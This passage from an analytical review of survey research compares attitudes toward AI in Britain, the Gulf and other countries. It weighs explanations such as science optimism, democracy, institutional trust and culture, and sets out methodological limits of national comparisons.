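The difference in benefits may arise because Gulf ratings were already high. Other people's experience closed about a fifth of the distance to the top of the scale in both groups. High initial ratings can't explain the result for concerns, which had plenty of room to fall in the Gulf too. Comparing the size of these effects requires equal loadings, but the researchers ran separate exploratory factor analyses instead of testing for them. "Positive change" was a weaker part of the benefits factor in the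 Gulf, with loadings of 0.52 to 0.62 against 0.77 to 0.83 in Britain. It is the only one of the five questions that mentions society, and the AIAS-4 item with the unequal loading was similarly the one about humanity.

In the same survey, Rahman and colleagues varied how independently an AI system acted and how critical its task was. Ethical concerns were highest in both groups when a highly autonomous system did a critical task. Britons expected the least benefit to their well-being from systems that did a critical task with little autonomy. Arabs gave higher well-being ratings to systems with critical tasks. The researchers see this as optimism about AI autonomy, but the importance of the task seems a better explanation, because the ratings were higher whether autonomy was high or low.

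### One network of researchers

Raian Ali of Hamad Bin Khalifa University is an author of all nine papers, and the same Qatari grant funded both surveys. Several of the papers interpret their results using a framework that Montag, Nakov and Ali present in *Considering the IMPACT framework*. It lists culture among the influences on how people respond to AI. Christian Montag also helped develop the ATAI. This overlap isn't improper, but a poor translation or an unusual panel would affect many of the papers, and authors who share a framework are likely to offer the same cultural explanations.

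The Melbourne survey, which used different questions and larger samples, is the best independent comparison. It found that Britain and the two Gulf countries differed greatly in trust and expected benefits but very little in perceived risks, which matches the scenario survey. The well-being survey, however, found a clear gap in negative attitude. Liebherr and colleagues also cite their own unpublished analysis, in which Arabs were less fearful as well as more accepting. So there is good evidence that Gulf respondents expect more benefit from AI than Britons do, and weaker evidence that they fear it less.

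Kerbage and colleagues, who work outside this network, also studied locus of control and fear of AI among young Arabs, but they had no British group. They cite research in which many Emirati radiologists and radiographers rejected the idea that AI could influence their field, and many Saudi health workers feared for their jobs. General enthusiasm for AI in the Gulf doesn't necessarily extend to people's own professions.

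Other researchers could check some of these results now, because the network has put data from its surveys online. If the files include answers to each acceptance and fear item, they could test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal across groups. With 281 people per group and the assumptions of the earlier sample-size formula, the test would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting a half-point difference in intercepts.

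## Why does trust in AI vary between countries?

Britain and the Gulf differ in income, religion, government and much else, so comparing the two can't show why Gulf respondents expect more from AI. Surveys of 20 or more countries allow somewhat better tests. The explanations researchers have proposed are religion, economic prospects, political regime, trust in institutions, cultural values and optimism about science. Several fit the same countries equally well, and some that explain differences between individuals well don't explain differences between countries.

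### Optimism about science, and religion

Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model on World Values Survey data from 24 countries to predict whether people considered AI good or bad for humanity. The model used 287 other variables covering people's values, circumstances and habits. Given a random pair of people, one favourable to AI and one unfavourable, it correctly identified which was which 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

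By far the best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. Flanders and Nungsari built a separate model for each country and ran it repeatedly. This question was among the ten most useful predictors in at least some runs in all 24 countries, and in at least half the runs in 20 of them. No other variable was in the top ten that often in more than five countries.

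We would expect people's opinions of AI and of science in general to be related, since AI is a technology. Flanders and Nungsari reply that AI also raises particular worries about surveillance, jobs and opaque decisions, so people can welcome science in general and still dislike AI. They are right, but the correlation doesn't explain why some people are optimistic about both.

Science optimism also explains differences between people better than differences between countries. This is clear from the three groups of countries that Flanders and Nungsari formed without using the AI question.

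| Country group | Favourable to AI, among people with an opinion (%) | Change with one standard deviation more science optimism (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco) | 65.7 | No clear change |
| Mixed (ten countries, including Nigeria, Colombia and Pakistan) | 57.3 | +8.0 |
| Secular (ten countries, including Sweden, Japan and the United States) | 61.0 | +14.3 |

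The religious-traditional group was the most favourable to AI but the least optimistic about science. Within this group, science optimists were no more favourable to AI than others, although the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only four countries. A model trained on the other 23 countries did little better than guessing in each of these four. Egyptians and Moroccans who are favourable to AI therefore probably have different reasons from Swedes who are.

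The same data give little support to religion as an explanation. Flanders and Nungsari also divided individual respondents into 11 types by values and social position. The least favourable type, at 49 per cent, was religious and conservative about family life, but three other religious types were at 60 or 61 per cent. The most favourable type, at 62 per cent, was secular, but another highly secular type, common in Canada and Sweden, was at only 54 per cent.

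The most common type of respondent in the religious-traditional countries is strict about personal morality, has few resources and supports redistribution. About 60 per cent of this group viewed AI favourably, but none of the 11 values that Flanders and Nungsari measured clearly distinguished them from the other 40 per cent. The survey therefore does not explain why many people in these countries view AI favourably.

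### Income and economic expectations

In the Melbourne study, people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in advanced ones. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly reports that adults in developed countries generally rate AI as more of a threat than adults elsewhere do. People in poorer countries might trust AI more because they have more to gain from it, or because they have heard less about its risks.

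Poushter and colleagues found a strong correlation between a country's income and how much its people had heard about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. This correlation concerns only awareness, though it is sometimes cited as evidence about attitudes. Within countries, people who have heard more about AI tend to be more enthusiastic about it. Young adults and people with more education had generally heard more about AI and were also less worried about it. These differences among individuals don't fit the idea that people in poorer countries like AI because they know little about it.

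Expectations may matter more than present income. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought AI would benefit the economy. But expecting AI to bring prosperity is already a favourable opinion of AI, so this correlation is close to circular. A better test would measure optimism without mentioning AI, as Yankouskaya and colleagues did when they asked people in 35 countries how optimistic they were about their own future. Very optimistic people were 5 to 11 percentage points more willing than less optimistic people to give AI roles such as teacher or doctor. This difference is much too small to account for the gap between Egypt and France.

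### Political regime

People in less democratic countries report more favourable attitudes to AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the 47 national averages from the Melbourne study with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10 (most democratic). The table shows how much lower each average was for every additional point on the index.

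| What the model also takes into account | Acceptance | Trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Income, age, sex and education | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

On its own, the index accounted for about half of the variation between countries. When the model included the other variables, the link remained statistically significant for acceptance and for how trustworthy people considered AI, but not for trust itself. The estimate for trust was still negative, but its margin of error included both zero and a relationship more than twice as strong as the estimate.

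Kiss and Rosa-García's result persisted when they left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so a few autocracies where people are enthusiastic about AI don't produce it on their own. It also held with two other democracy indices and with scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Taking democracy into account reduced the difference between emerging and advanced economies by 35 to 40 per cent.

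The remaining link is modest, however. For two countries five points apart on democracy, the full model predicts a difference of about 0.23 points in acceptance and 0.34 in trustworthiness. Egypt and Britain differ by 1.0 and 0.9 points on these measures, so a five-point gap in democracy would account for about a quarter of their difference in acceptance and a little over a third of their difference in trustworthiness.

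Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with unexplained official decisions get used to them and so mind less when a machine's decisions are opaque. They also suggest that people may learn to defer to authority, or come to defend the system they live under. They didn't measure any of these attitudes. Another possibility is that people in authoritarian states are careful about what they tell pollsters. Where the government promotes AI heavily, as in the Gulf, criticizing it may feel like criticizing the government.

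Controlling for AI literacy reduces the link between democracy and trust by more than two thirds, but this result is also hard to interpret because the literacy measure relies partly on how skilled people say they are. A country where people tend to choose high numbers will score high on both skill and trust. The control may therefore remove the effect of a real cause of trust, the effect of a habit of choosing high numbers, or some of each.

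Evidence from a narrower range of countries is mixed. Kiss and Rosa-García describe a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in "flawed" democracies were more positive about AI overall and trusted their governments more than people in full democracies, but the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI products.

### Trusted institutions or distrusted people

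Some people may trust AI because they expect competent institutions to control it. Others may trust it because they distrust officials, judges or doctors and hope a machine will be fairer. Flanders and Nungsari call these the stewardship and substitution pathways. Confidence in government should go with favourable views of AI under stewardship and unfavourable views under substitution. If both pathways are common in the same country, they could cancel out, and a survey would find no relationship between trust in government and trust in AI.

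There is more evidence for stewardship. Poushter and colleagues found that people who were enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In India, where few people were mainly concerned about AI, 89 per cent trusted their country to regulate it. The share was lowest in Greece, one of the most concerned countries. In the World Values Survey, people with more confidence in institutions were also more favourable to AI in the mixed and secular groups of countries.

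This evidence doesn't show whether trust in regulation leads people to like AI or the reverse. People who like AI may think it needs little regulation, and so expect their government to cope. Trust in regulation also depends on who is in power. In March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, 54 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats.

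The evidence for substitution comes mostly from comparisons between AI and humans. Across 30 countries, Ipsos found that 54 per cent of people trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45 per cent trusted other people not to. Flanders and Nungsari also cite experiments by Molina and Sundar on online content moderation, in which people who distrusted other humans trusted AI more. In Flanders and Nungsari's own model, confidence in the government or in political leaders was sometimes associated with an unfavourable view of AI after controlling for the other variables. But the model includes many overlapping questions about trust, so the direction of any one association means little.

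The best evidence from Arab countries fits the stewardship explanation. In the Melbourne study, people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates considered current laws and safeguards for AI much more adequate than Britons did. People who believe this have less reason to worry about how companies and governments use AI. But these are national averages, so they don't show whether the Egyptians who consider the laws adequate are the same ones who trust AI. The answers may also reflect caution about criticizing the state.

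Kerbage and colleagues found that young people in Lebanon were more afraid of AI than young people elsewhere in the region. Because Lebanon's state and banks have failed so visibly since 2019, this is slight evidence against the idea that people turn to AI when they distrust human institutions. But the researchers didn't ask about institutions, and the countries' fear scores may not be comparable.

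No Arab survey has yet asked whether people would rather have a machine than an official decide their case. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by telling a random half of Egyptian respondents that an AI system will help judges, telling the other half that it will replace judges, and asking everyone how much they trust the courts. If the stewardship explanation is right, people who trust the courts should favour the system that helps judges, whereas if the substitution explanation is right, people who distrust the courts should favour the one that replaces them.

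### Which jobs people would give to AI

Attitudes may also depend on which traits people think AI could ever have. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 500 people in each country about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how much someone needs each of eight traits, including warmth, fairness, competence and imagination, to be good at each job. They then rated how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential, and how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

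For each job, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which a participant thought AI could meet their requirement. If someone wanted a judge to score 90 for fairness but thought AI could reach only 70, fairness would not count. Fear was about one point lower for each additional trait that counted.

This count explains only 0.4 per cent of the variation in fear between individuals. When Dong and colleagues used the average for each job in each country, it explained 40 per cent. Averaging the answers of 500 people removes most of their individual differences, so a weak tendency becomes easier to see. Some of the 40 per cent also comes from differences between jobs, because people almost everywhere feared AI judges most and AI journalists least. When the researchers controlled for job, the figure fell to 15 per cent. The expected pattern did not appear in China, Japan and Turkey, the three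 least fearful countries.

India, Saudi Arabia and the United States were the most fearful, with averages above 64. This is surprising for India and Saudi Arabia, which are also among the most trusting countries in the Melbourne study. People there may welcome AI as a tool but dread it as a judge or a nurse, which would be further evidence that acceptance and fear are separate attitudes. They may also tend to choose high numbers on surveys, which would raise both their trust and fear scores.

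Yankouskaya and colleagues asked a similar question about what people would let AI do for them. Ithra, a Saudi cultural centre, put four statements to internet users in 35 countries in an online survey in summer 2023. The last two columns show the model's estimates for people with low and high trust in online information (one standard deviation below and above average).

| Role for AI | Average willing (%) | Lowest and highest country (%) | Low trust (%) | High trust (%) |
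|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion for daily tasks | 75.7 | 50.8, 89.2 | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| Adviser on a minor mental health problem | 60.6 | 33.0, 85.9 | 56.7 | 76.8 |
| Teacher for one's child | 49.8 | 24.9, 77.4 | 38.2 | 61.6 |
| Doctor who makes a diagnosis | 45.3 | 25.6, 71.3 | 30.4 | 54.5 |

Trust in online information was the strongest predictor for every role. (The paper describes the answers as running from distrust to trust, but also describes higher scores as meaning less trust. The results make sense only if higher scores mean more trust.) Anxiety, loneliness and satisfaction with life were much weaker predictors.

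Accounting for these personal characteristics reduced the variation between countries by only about 28 per cent, and nearly 30 percentage points still separated the most willing country from the least willing. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were at the high end, and France, Sweden and Britain at the low end. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest trust in state-led technology, shortages of doctors and teachers, and the stigma of seeing a therapist as possible reasons. All are plausible, but their model included no country-level data that could test them.

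The Saudi results are the hardest to reconcile. Saudis were among the most afraid of AI taking over professional jobs in one survey and among the most willing to let it do so in the other. The jobs overlap only partly, and Dong and colleagues asked people to imagine AI at its full potential. But a habit of agreeing or choosing high numbers could also produce both results, because it would make a person look fearful in the first survey and willing in the second. Comparing the order in which Saudis rank the jobs would avoid that problem, and both surveys have the data to do it.

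### Cultural dimensions

Researchers often summarize national culture with scores on a few dimensions, most of them developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Three come up regularly in work on AI:

- *Individualism* is how far people see themselves as independent individuals and not as members of a family or group. Its opposite is collectivism.
- *Power distance* is how readily people accept that power is distributed unequally.
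- *Uncertainty avoidance* is how uncomfortable people are with ambiguous or unpredictable situations.

There is little evidence that people are on average warier of AI where uncertainty avoidance is high, or readier to accept it from the authorities where power distance is high. Dong and colleagues compared fear of AI in each of six jobs with individualism, power distance and three other Hofstede dimensions, but not with uncertainty avoidance, the most relevant one. They also looked at national income, religiosity, the rule of law, how strictly a culture enforces its norms and other national characteristics. None correlated significantly with fear of AI in any of the jobs. This counts somewhat against Yankouskaya and colleagues' suggestion that people in strict cultures such as Egypt's find it easier to delegate to AI, although fear and willingness to delegate are different things.

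*The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) found that countries high in individualism were better prepared for AI, and those high in power distance or uncertainty avoidance were less well prepared. But readiness describes a country's institutions and infrastructure, not its people's opinions. For example, the United States is highly prepared for AI, but its people are highly uneasy about it.

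Culture may affect what people's attitudes to AI depend on more than how favourable those attitudes are. Flanders and Nungsari cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that national culture changed the strength of several links between people's beliefs and their attitude to AI or intention to adopt it. For example, the belief that AI is useful might influence people's intentions more in one country than in another, even if average trust is the same in both.

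*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) found that in all 12 countries, people trusted AI more if they had positive attitudes to it and if technology made them feel connected to others. Feeling competent with technology, feeling in control of it and being confident about using AI predicted trust only in some countries. None of the countries was Arab.

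Culture may also affect what kind of AI people want. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. They expected people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings to want control over AI, and people who see themselves as part of their surroundings to want connection with it. Each participant read about one of six imaginary systems, such as an AI that manages the home, and then chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI.

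| The ideal AI ... | European Americans (%) | African Americans (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24 | 44 | 82 |
| has autonomy | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| needs care from people | 17 | 31 | 59 |
| behaves differently in different situations | 33 | 40 | 89 |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20 | 20 | 52 |

On five-point scales, Chinese participants rated connection with AI as 1.2 points more important than European Americans did, and control over it as 0.5 points less important. A tendency to agree with statements can't explain the choices in the table, because participants had to choose one description from each pair. Translation might explain part of the difference between the Chinese and American participants, but it can't explain why African Americans valued connection 0.5 points more than European Americans did, since both groups answered in English.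 However, the Chinese participants were almost nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and all three samples were small and recruited online.

If Ge and colleagues are right, some Western unease may be a reaction to the idea of machines acting on their own, which the Chinese participants found appealing. But the study didn't measure trust, and people who want an AI with feelings may not trust the AI that exists. The study also provides little evidence about Arabs. Egypt and China are both often called collectivist, but they differ in religion, history and politics, so we can only guess whether Egyptians want the same things from AI as the Chinese.

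In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia weigh 11 ethical principles against one another by choosing between medical, financial and educational AI systems that followed different principles. Participants cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency and least about sustainability and solidarity, but preferences varied with the country and the use. The largest group, 47 per cent of participants, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. People therefore differed substantially here too, and a label such as "Chinese values" or "Western values" would hide those differences.

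### What national correlations can't show

All these explanations are hard to test because there are few countries to compare. With 20 countries, as in Dong and colleagues' study, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between income and fear were 0.40, a study of that size would miss it more than half the time. The sample size for these correlations is the 20 countries, not the 10,000 people surveyed, so the study's failure to find any link with income, religion or culture is weaker evidence against one than it may appear.

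The proposed causes also overlap. Democracies tend to be richer, older and more individualist than other countries, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. When a model contains overlapping variables, the standard error (the uncertainty) of each estimate grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the differences in one variable that the others account for. Kiss and Rosa-García's published standard errors imply that income, age, sex and education together account for roughly three quarters of the differences in democracy. That doubles the uncertainty about democracy's own role. With everything included, their model has 11 explanatory variables for 47 countries, or about four countries for each. They acknowledge that they couldn't add many more without fitting chance patterns.

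Even a strong correlation between countries, well separated from other factors, doesn't show how individuals think. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. For example, graduates could be more favourable to AI than other people in both a rich and a poor country, even if the rich country had more graduates and was less favourable overall.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
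| Graduates' share of adults (%) | 60 | 20 |
| Graduates favourable to AI (%) | 50 | 70 |
| Others favourable to AI (%) | 40 | 60 |
| All adults favourable to AI (%) | 46 | 62 |

In each country, graduates are more favourable to AI than non-graduates, but the country with more graduates is less favourable overall. Someone who saw only the bottom row and the shares of graduates could wrongly conclude that education makes people dislike AI. Real data contain similar reversals. In the World Values Survey, the countries least optimistic about science are the most favourable to AI, but in most of the other countries, people who are optimistic about science are more favourable to AI.

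The same fallacy affects explanations based on culture. A country's individualism score is an average, and many Egyptians are more individualist than many Britons. Srite and Karahanna measured each person's cultural values and found that other people's opinions had more influence on the intention to use a technology among people who disliked uncertainty. A similar study could test whether Egyptians who dislike uncertainty are more afraid of AI than other Egyptians. If they aren't, Egypt's national score for dislike of uncertainty is a poor explanation for Egyptian attitudes.

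A factor that predicts individual attitudes doesn't necessarily explain differences between countries. Trust in online information is the best predictor of who will let AI teach their children, but Yankouskaya and colleagues' model leaves most of the differences between countries unexplained.

### Differences within countries are larger

Attitudes toward AI vary far more within countries than between them. Yankouskaya and colleagues' published figures imply that differences between countries account for only about 8 per cent of the variation left after accounting for personal characteristics. Dong and colleagues measured fear of AI in six jobs, and for each job the share is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. National averages typically differed by 4 to 6 points on the 100-point scale, while people within a country differed by roughly 30. Bautista and colleagues found similarly small shares.

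A gap of nearly 30 points between two countries is consistent with a share of 8 per cent because these are the two most extreme of 35 countries, and most of the others are much closer together. Differences within countries can also be large. On average across the 35 countries, 49 per cent of men but only 35 per cent of women would let an AI doctor diagnose them, with other characteristics held equal. The share willing to do so was 24 points higher among people with high trust in online information than among those with low trust.

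Grouping people by their values instead of their nationality does little to explain their attitudes toward AI. Flanders and Nungsari's 11 types account for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in whether people consider AI good or bad for humanity. Every type contains large numbers of people on both sides, so knowing that someone is a religious traditionalist or a secular liberal does little to predict what they think of AI.
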